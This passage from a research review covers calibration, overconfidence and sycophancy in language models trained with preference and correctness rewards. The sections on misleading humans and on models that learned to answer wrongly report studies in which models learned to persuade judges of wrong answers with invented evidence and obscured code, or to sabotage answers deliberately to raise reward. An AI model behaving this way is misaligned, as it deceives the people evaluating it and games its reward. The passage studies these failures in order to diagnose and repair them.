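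Leng and colleagues next ran PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 20,480 prompts, and tested the resulting models on six datasets. They report that PPO made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. On Llama 3, PPO lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons with the SFT model (six datasets, each with and without written reasoning). On Mistral without written reasoning, PPO raised ECE on five of the six datasets, by at most 0.017.

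A second PPO run gives clearer evidence. In the ordinary run, the prompts did not ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model had no ratings to reward. The second run added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. These are the results for Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, along with two repairs explained below:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
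|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 93% for the SFT model, 94% after ordinary PPO and 99.7% after PPO with confidence requests. Ordinary PPO therefore hardly changed stated confidence on this dataset, and ECE fell because the model got more questions right. Once the reward model could score the ratings, the language model learned to give near-certain ratings almost every time, and they became useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

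### Repairing the reward

The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. For each comparison in an existing dataset, Leng and colleagues made four replies by attaching a high rating h or a low rating l to the preferred reply y₊ and to the rejected reply y₋. They then trained the reward model further on the loss

−log σ(R(y₊, h) − R(y₊, l)) − log σ(R(y₋, l) − R(y₋, h))

Each term is a Bradley-Terry loss for two copies of one reply that differ only in the confidence rating. The first term trains the reward model to score the preferred reply higher when it comes with high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected reply higher when it comes with low confidence. This method needs no answer key, but it treats winning a comparison as a sign of being right, so it rewards high confidence in a wrong reply that beat a worse one. The pairs also don't show when 60% would be the right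 confidence rating.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence statement from the reply, obtains a score r̂ for the rest, and compares that score with a running average Δ of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5) = Δ + 2(r̂ − Δ)s

Higher confidence therefore raises the reward of an above-average reply and lowers that of a below-average one. But the formula is linear in s, so it rewards rounding confidence to 0 or 1, as absolute error does, and isn't a proper score. The running average is also a questionable baseline, because it pools scores from different prompts and Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero across prompts.

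Both repairs nevertheless lowered ECE. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, Llama 3's ECE without written reasoning was 0.425 under ordinary PPO, 0.399 with PPO-M and 0.349 with PPO-C. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, hardly changed (8.00 for PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C). PPO-C's ECE of 0.046 on CommonsenseQA shows that the model had not rounded its confidence to 0 or 1, perhaps because the training run was too short to reach the optimum. However, AUROC on that dataset was no better than before PPO, so the repairs brought stated confidence closer to overall accuracy without making it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

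A version for DPO, which adds the two PPO-M terms to the ordinary DPO loss, did better on this point. On a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO, it lowered ECE in eleven of twelve comparisons and raised AUROC in all twelve. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data reached only 0.346 and 0.60, so the confidence pairs account for much of the gain.

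### Overconfidence in newer models

These models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B and 14B. It tested them on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, whereas Leng and colleagues collected confidence ratings. Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common after instruction tuning. For Qwen3 8B, the number of such answers rose from 50 to 1,768, and ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.400.

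Huang and colleagues attribute most of this increase to changes in the models' weights, but their own control suggests that the weights account for less of it. They removed the chat formatting and gave three instruction-tuned models the same bare prompts as the pretrained ones. Confident errors from Llama 3 8B fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the pretrained model, so about 85% of the increase disappeared with the formatting. About two-thirds disappeared for Qwen3 8B and about half for Mistral 7B. The measure may explain part of this if chat formatting leads to longer answers, because a ten-token sentence with nine certain tokens and one token at 60% has a geometric mean probability of 0.95.

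The conversational setting can also raise a model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points to evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. The paper also describes another explanation, preference collapse, in which optimizing for human preferences concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of others that may be correct. The two explanations are compatible, and comparing a pretrained model with a finished assistant can't show how much each contributes.

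*The Alignment Paradox* reports a more targeted experiment that changed only the preference loss. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between winner and loser grows, so repeated training on the same pairs keeps widening the margin. The researchers capped the margin at a level that depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In training runs with several passes through the data, Mistral 7B made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors (850 fewer) with the cap than with standard DPO. Both versions learned from comparisons, so this is good evidence that the usual pairwise loss itself adds some overconfidence, at least when training is long.

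### More approval without more accuracy

Preference training can also change whether people notice errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

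The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for the first task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the second, both with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of single answers and the other to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated the judges in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

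New judges then evaluated answers to 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO. The 35 judges for QuALITY had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programming judges, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
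|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of single answers (QuALITY) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons (QuALITY) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple unit tests (APPS) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved under any of the three rewards. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there comes from how the wrong answers looked. On QuALITY, the trained model's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. On APPS, its faulty programs often passed every test a judge wrote. Their code was also more tangled, which made errors harder to find by reading. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying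 less hard.

Wen and colleagues also report that the QuALITY judges became fully confident in more wrong answers. The study's confidence figures deserve less weight, especially in programming, because of how it paid its judges. A fully confident programming judge earned $9 for being right and $1 for being wrong, while choosing "unsure" earned $2. A judge with a 50% chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a proper scoring rule and that they had wanted to discourage "unsure".

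In the most informative comparison, a control run used the same training method but rewarded true correctness. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. PPO could therefore improve these models when the reward was accurate, and the misleading answers came mainly from the gap between what the reward measured and what was correct. The models are small and old, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. But a developer who collects quick ratings on long documents or difficult code faces much the same conditions.

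### Model judges and their instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how the instructions to a model judge affect sycophancy. They screened 3,602 values, such as empathy and courtesy, for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies, and selected 20. For each value, they used two grading rubrics, one that emphasized the value and one that emphasized its opposite. The judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, graded single replies from 1 to 5. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on these grades with GRPO for 1,000 steps, once for each rubric and once with a neutral judge.

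They then gave each trained model about 3,300 messages designed to invite undue agreement. Models trained with the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for the neutral judge. The emphasized rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement than the opposite rubrics for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points. The overall gap of 2.95 points had been 0.34 after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it might have kept growing in a longer run.

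The rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but some came close to prescribing it. The social harmony rubric favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", while many of the opposite rubrics explicitly favored corrections. A gap of three points is modest given such blunt instructions, and the emphasized rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by only about two points over the neutral judge.

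As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, and the gaps went in both directions. Emphasizing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing intellectual objectivity or clinical precision reduced it. A model judge can therefore push training either way, depending on its rubric. Since the main experiment used values chosen to produce sycophancy, its average is weak evidence of how often ordinary rubrics cause it. The main experiment also used only one small model and one training method.

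### A direct reward for agreeing with errors

Training for sycophancy might also damage a model's calibration if agreement displaced the model's own beliefs. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3 8B with GRPO for 750 steps on prompts that each contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for language that sounded certain. The control was a second copy of the model trained by SFT on 3,000 correct trivia answers.

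All three versions then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with no user suggesting an answer. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophancy-trained model. The increase of 0.006 over the original could easily be chance (p = 0.38), as could the difference from the control (p = 0.41).

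The result rules out a large effect in this run. Treating the published 95% intervals for the two ECE values as independent gives a rough range of −0.03 to +0.04 for the true change. That excludes a rise near the 0.36 that Huang and colleagues measured for Qwen3 8B, but a rise of a few hundredths remains possible and could matter to someone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to check. The result is weaker evidence about longer training. Before training, Qwen3 8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect.

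The reward also depended on what the model said to a user with a false belief, while the test measured token probabilities on neutral questions. A model could learn to flatter users and still have well-calibrated probabilities when nobody states an opinion. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that brief sycophancy training doesn't broadly damage calibration, but no evidence about how confident the model says it is when it agrees with a mistaken user.

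### How much is due to the judge and how much to the format

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the source of the reward affected misleading answers more than its format did. In question answering, rewards fitted to single judgements raised approval of wrong answers by 24.1 points, and rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons raised it by 23.5. In programming, the reward was an automatic check with only two tests, without comparisons or a human-trained reward model, and it produced the same kind of failure. Rewarding true correctness largely prevented this failure. However, the two question-answering rewards came from different people judging different material, so this is only a rough test of format.

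The inflated confidence ratings are harder to attribute to human approval. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so raters seldom had the chance to prefer a high rating to a low one. The reward models may have generalized from a preference for confident language, or they may have associated low numbers with poor replies. The models' bias reflects how they extrapolate as well as what people like.

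Training on pairs built from an answer key removes human approval from the signal. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same data from seven benchmarks, using SFT, GRPO or DPO. They measured confidence from the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
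|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE relative to the original model, which had already undergone GRPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues conclude that both methods damage calibration. SFT did much better than either. Its loss is the log score on the correct output, which trains the model to match its probabilities to the data, while GRPO and DPO reward moving probability toward the better answer. Overconfidence persisted whether training used scores (GRPO) or pairs (DPO), without any human raters, so the comparison format can't be its only cause.

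Training on comparisons can also reduce overconfidence. In *LoVeC* (2025), a study of confidence statements in long answers, GPT-4o checked the facts and labelled which of two replies was preferable. DPO on these pairs reduced the overconfidence of Llama 3 8B, while the model trained by SFT remained severely overconfident. When Llama 3 8B labelled its own replies instead, the results were slightly worse but still better than those of the strongest earlier method. DPO's advantage over SFT here reverses the ranking that Xie and colleagues found. The behaviour that the pairs reward seems to matter at least as much as the use of pairs, as the confidence pairs of Leng and colleagues also suggest.

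None of these studies cleanly separates the judges' effect on calibration from that of the feedback format. A clean test would have the same judges assess the same replies, then train one group of models on their choices and another on their scores, with the same algorithm and number of steps. It would also repeat both conditions with an answer key in place of the judges. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports attributing most of the added persuasiveness of wrong answers to inaccurate judgements, and some sycophancy to badly written rubrics. The pairwise loss probably adds to overconfidence in token probabilities, but nobody has measured how much it contributes in a full RLHF pipeline.

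## Experiments that train on an answer key

Training on an answer key does not reward a confident tone, yet the resulting models still tend to claim near-certainty. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward for correctness alone, then asked the finished model for its confidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. ECE fell because the model got more answers right. Its average stated confidence, estimated by adding accuracy and ECE, rose from about 93% to nearly 100%, and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). On six unfamiliar datasets, where training hardly changed accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

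*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes the same drift in Qwen3 8B. GRPO with a correctness reward raised the model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. The size of the effect varies, and in the comparison by Xie and colleagues, GRPO lowered ECE slightly. But none of these runs brought calibration close to what a scoring rule can achieve.

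### Adding a Brier score

RLCR subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the correctness reward. Damani and colleagues applied it to the same base model, using GRPO with 32 replies per question and no drift penalty. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a short analysis of what could be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, but a third lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs and another third lacked both, so on many questions the model could do little better than guess.

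One such question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The model trained only on correctness answered that he was American. The RLCR model noted that the paragraphs mentioned his French and Italian films but not his nationality, and answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The answer key gives "Lithuanian-born French", so a checker that requires an exact match would reject both answers.

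The table shows results for ordinary HotpotQA questions, which include both paragraphs, and averages for the six unfamiliar datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifiers and the probe separately estimate confidence in the correctness-trained model's answers, so they have the same accuracy as that model.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
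|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| + classifier, log score | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| + classifier, Brier score | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| + linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
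| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, and its accuracy was within the margin of error of the correctness-only model's. AUROC also rose, so the model wasn't just giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers as training data. On three mathematics test sets, ECE was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR, at almost the same accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%). On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.25 but also reduced accuracy slightly, from 52.5% to 50.9%.

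RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the correctness-trained model the same prompt, its HotpotQA ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer who wants short replies can drop the analysis and keep much of the improvement.

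They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they forbade the resulting model to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. That fits the theory, since the best choice under this reward depends only on whether the model's confidence is above or below one half. This ECE is not a fair measure of how well the model abstains.

### Using a separate model for confidence

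A developer could leave the answering model unchanged and train another to predict whether its answers are right. Damani and colleagues did this with a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B, which read each question and solution and learned from the answer key. On mathematics, this classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. Because the classifier was also trained with a scoring rule, its success supports scoring rules in general more than it supports training one model both to answer and to judge its answers.

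RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tasks, at least after training on HotpotQA. RLCR also needs only one model. Damani and colleagues suggest that its confidence estimates generalize better because they share the representations that produce the answer, or because they have to keep adapting as the answers improve during training. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

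A short stage of supervised training let RLCR match the classifier on mathematics. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write a specific analysis of the uncertainties in each of 500 solutions from the base model, then fine-tuned the model on the result before reinforcement learning. AUROC rose to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training.

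The linear probe did badly in these tests, but it read the model's last layer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a probe placed just before the answer, and also reports that estimates for unfamiliar questions got worse in layers near the output. On trivia questions, Qwen3 14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe's estimate. The researchers then replaced the confidence in the model's own written reasoning with the probe's estimate and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited text. The new model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia and 0.113 on unfamiliar factual questions, where the original model's ECE was 0.542.

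The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. It only weakly distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65. Such a signal can help a user decide when to check an answer, but it is much less useful for choosing between answers such as 1968 and 1969.

### Models that learned to answer wrongly

Under some combinations of correctness and calibration rewards, a model can get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. To test whether models learn to do this, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on four datasets: BigMath and DeepMath (both mathematics problems), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The table shows accuracy after training, with some of the datasets split by difficulty.

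| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Missing paragraphs, easy | Missing paragraphs, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
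| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

With either of the two unsafe mixtures, the model abstained on DeepMath altogether, including the easy problems, but it abstained selectively on the questions with missing paragraphs. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might welcome that answer, but the checker counted it as an ordinary error.

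The theory predicts when sabotage raises the reward, but not whether the model will learn it in training. With the Brier term doubled, sabotage should have raised the reward on the many hard BigMath problems where the model had less than an even chance of being right, yet accuracy there hardly changed. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the model was right about two-thirds of the time, neither unsafe mixture did much damage.

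Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the log score. In an artificial task, their model had to predict the next draw from a random process with five outcomes after seeing at most five draws. The log-score version nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its ECE was 0 and its accuracy was 0%, while RLCR reached 34.4%. But when they trained a 7B model with the log score on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, it still got 59.5% of ordinary HotpotQA questions right. An unsafe reward can therefore cause no trouble on one model or dataset and eliminate most of the accuracy on another.

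Tan and colleagues found no sabotage when training with the capped log score, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Accuracy mostly stayed close with the safe rewards too, but the Brier-log hybrid's accuracy on DeepMath was 30% to 43% lower than the correctness-only model's, depending on problem difficulty. Under the hybrid, an honest answer with a small chance p of being right has an expected reward of about p²/2, half of what RLCR gives. This weak incentive on difficult problems may have slowed learning, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

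The same runs tested whether a developer can choose the direction of the remaining error. Tan and colleagues ordered eight safe rewards from those that penalize understatement more to those that penalize overstatement more, with the correctness reward at the overconfident end. They then compared average confidence with accuracy in three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Models generally became less overconfident along this order, as predicted, except for Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, which often failed to follow the required answer format. The order predicts only relative bias, so a reward at the cautious end need not produce an underconfident model. On BigMath, the model trained with the hybrid was well calibrated.

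### How accuracy can rise while ranking gets worse

Training on a correctness reward can damage a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the reward doesn't depend on confidence. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trace the damage to how GRPO weights its updates. They measure confidence by the average log-probability per token of the whole reply, so a fluent, predictable reply counts as confident. Their ranking score is the chance that a right reply has higher confidence than a wrong reply to the same question.

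Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's comparison with the group average amounts to comparing every right reply in the group with every wrong one. Let t be the right reply's confidence minus the wrong reply's. To a first approximation, GRPO's update minimizes the loss −t, averaged over these pairs, so every pair has the same weight, whether t is already large or still negative.

This loss can favour a model that ranks fewer pairs correctly. Suppose that one model's right reply leads by 3 in one pair and trails by 0.1 in another. The model ranks only one pair correctly, but its average lead is 1.45. A second model with a lead of 0.1 in both pairs ranks both correctly, but its loss is worse because its average lead is only 0.1. According to Wang, Lou and colleagues, GRPO in practice overfits the easy examples and makes the model more certain of both right and wrong replies.

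Their remedy, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), replaces −t with

log(1 + e^(−t/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the weight changes with t. At τ = 0.5, a pair in which the wrong reply leads by 0.5 has 2.7 times the weight of one in which the right reply leads by 0.5. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to pairs that the answer key has labelled. Pairwise comparison thus improves the ranking here, because the judge is reliable and the aim is to put right answers above wrong ones.

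CAPO also filters out replies that are likely to be noise. It drops correct replies that have very low probability under the original model, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong replies that have very high probability, since these may contain sound reasoning with a small slip. Accuracy stagnated or fell without this filter. Adding the filter alone to GRPO didn't improve the ranking, so the new loss is necessary too.

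The researchers trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 problems. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7B model's ranking score was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy was similar or better. When they used confidence to choose among sampled answers, CAPO solved 38.3% of the 2024 and 2025 problems and GRPO 33.3%, a difference of about three problems out of 60.

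The run by Xie and colleagues, in which GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, doesn't contradict this. Their measure pooled answers to different questions, so a model could score well by recognizing hard questions even if it couldn't rank its answers to any one of them. CAPO's own measure uses a reply's average token probability, which isn't the chance that the reply is right, so a better ranking doesn't give the user a reliable percentage. The experiments also cover only mathematics.

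### Teaching every confidence value at once

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model outputs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems. They also proved that the expected update for each value shrinks in proportion as the model gives that value less often. If a model gives "30%" once in 1,000 replies, a group of 32 replies has only about a 3% chance of containing it.

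Training Qwen3 8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. The model's confidence moved among a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Damani and colleagues also saw a weaker effect on Qwen3 8B. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered its ECE from 0.36 to 0.23, while OLMo 2 7B's fell from 0.38 to 0.09. Their main results came from a base model, whereas Qwen3 8B had already been trained extensively as an assistant, which may have narrowed the range of numbers it would try. These results are stronger evidence against the training procedure than against the scoring rule, because the model seldom received a reward for the values it needed to learn.

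Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the replies are right, a right one gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model learns to state these targets but imitates the reasoning only of right replies. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target, so the model practises low values as often as high ones. Starting from this stage improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks.

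Supervised training can also apply the scoring rule itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and check the answer against the key. They then read off the probability q_i that the model gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100, and minimize

Σ q_i · (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the expected Brier score over all the numbers the model might state. If the model would say "90" with probability 0.6 and "50" with probability 0.4, a wrong answer costs 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.59. Each example provides a direct signal about all 101 values, so the model doesn't have to stumble on the right one. The best response is to put all the probability on the whole percentage closest to the real chance of being right.

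Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, so direct supervision doesn't guarantee good calibration either. The method tries to improve only the model's confidence estimates, while RLCR also tries to improve its answers.

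### Agents that predict their own success

A confident mistake may do more harm when an agent is carrying out a task in many steps than when a chatbot is answering a question, because the agent's later steps build on the mistake. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model after each action, before it sees the outcome, whether the action will succeed. The model can predict success, predict failure, or say that it is uncertain. If it wrongly predicts success or failure, training multiplies the weight of that action's update by 1 + α, where α is usually between 0.5 and 2.

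The prediction itself earns no reward, so this isn't a scoring rule and the model has no direct incentive to be honest. Zhang and colleagues expect the predictions to improve because the same network produces both the predictions and the actions. They present this as a motivation for the method, not as a guarantee.

They first tested it on single-step tasks with OLMo 3 7B. The baseline was self-distillation, in which the model learns from a version of itself that is given the feedback. At the end of training, 34.2% of the actions the baseline model predicted would succeed on science questions failed. With α = 0.5, this rate fell to 20.9%, and average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. On a tool-use task, the failure rate fell from 40.7% to 33.6% with α = 1.

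Two controls suggest that the surprise signal explains only part of these gains. Giving extra weight to all failures, whether or not the model expected them, scored 25.0% on the science questions, close to the full method's 23.9% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. On the tool-use task, giving extra weight to randomly chosen actions scored 36.3%, which was enough to produce more than half of the improvement. The method also reduced overconfidence in gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model.

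In conversations with a simulated user, the agents had the opposite problem and mostly underrated actions that succeeded. Adding the method to GRPO with α = 1 lowered the failure rate among predicted successes from 5.3% to 3.1%. With α = 2 the rate fell to 2.5%, but largely because the agent began to predict failure almost every time. A language model judged success in these conversations, so the agent was learning to predict that judge's verdicts.

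### New topics, new prompts and users who disagree

An average over unfamiliar datasets can hide large calibration errors on individual ones. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.06 on one trivia set, but 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because its usual near-certainty happened to suit such easy questions. The classifier trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.42 on CommonsenseQA.

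If RLCR's calibration errors on each dataset all ran in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence would then be only 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 79 points higher. Damani and colleagues also found that when they sampled the model repeatedly on unfamiliar questions, it could give contradictory answers high confidence. For instance, it might answer 1968 in one sample and 1969 in another, with confidences that add up to more than 100%. Users would still have to test the model on questions from their own field to set a confidence threshold for checking answers.

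ConfTuner shows a similar pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia questions but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.20, but AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. The model became less confident about popular misconceptions, but its confidence was only slightly better at separating correct answers from misconceptions it had repeated.

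Confidence training carries over better to some changes of wording. Li and colleagues trained Llama to give its confidence as a percentage, then asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Average AUROC over five datasets was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. When they asked it to express uncertainty in ordinary prose and had GPT-4o convert the phrases to percentages, ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.19 without training. The trained Llama could also estimate whether GPT-4o's answers were right, with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own estimates. These results suggest that the model learned something about which answers are reliable, not just a different way of using numbers.

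A user's opinion is a harder test, and the main experiments on RLCR, safe rewards, CAPO, ConfTuner and Prospective Hindsight don't measure sycophancy. Even in TruthfulQA, no user insists on a misconception. A model could answer 1969 with 60% confidence when asked neutrally, then switch to 1968 with 90% confidence when the user sounds sure of 1968. A proper scoring rule would penalize that switch if training included such conversations. These experiments trained on plain questions, so the models weren't trained to judge how much weight a user's opinion deserves.

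*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tests GRPO with a reward designed to reduce sycophancy. When the user suggested an answer, a form of pressure absent from training, sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points across five models. When the user challenged an answer the model had already given, it fell by only 0 to 4 points. Since even training aimed at sycophancy carried over unevenly from one kind of pressure to another, it is risky to assume that confidence training on neutral questions would protect against either kind.

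## Experiments where the answer key is late, partial or missing

The training runs in the previous section could check every answer immediately, but many questions don't allow this. Nobody can mark a forecast until the outcome is known. A test can expose a bug in a program but can't show that the program has none. A long biography may mix twenty true claims with five false ones. Some questions can't be checked at all.

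### Forecasts scored after the event

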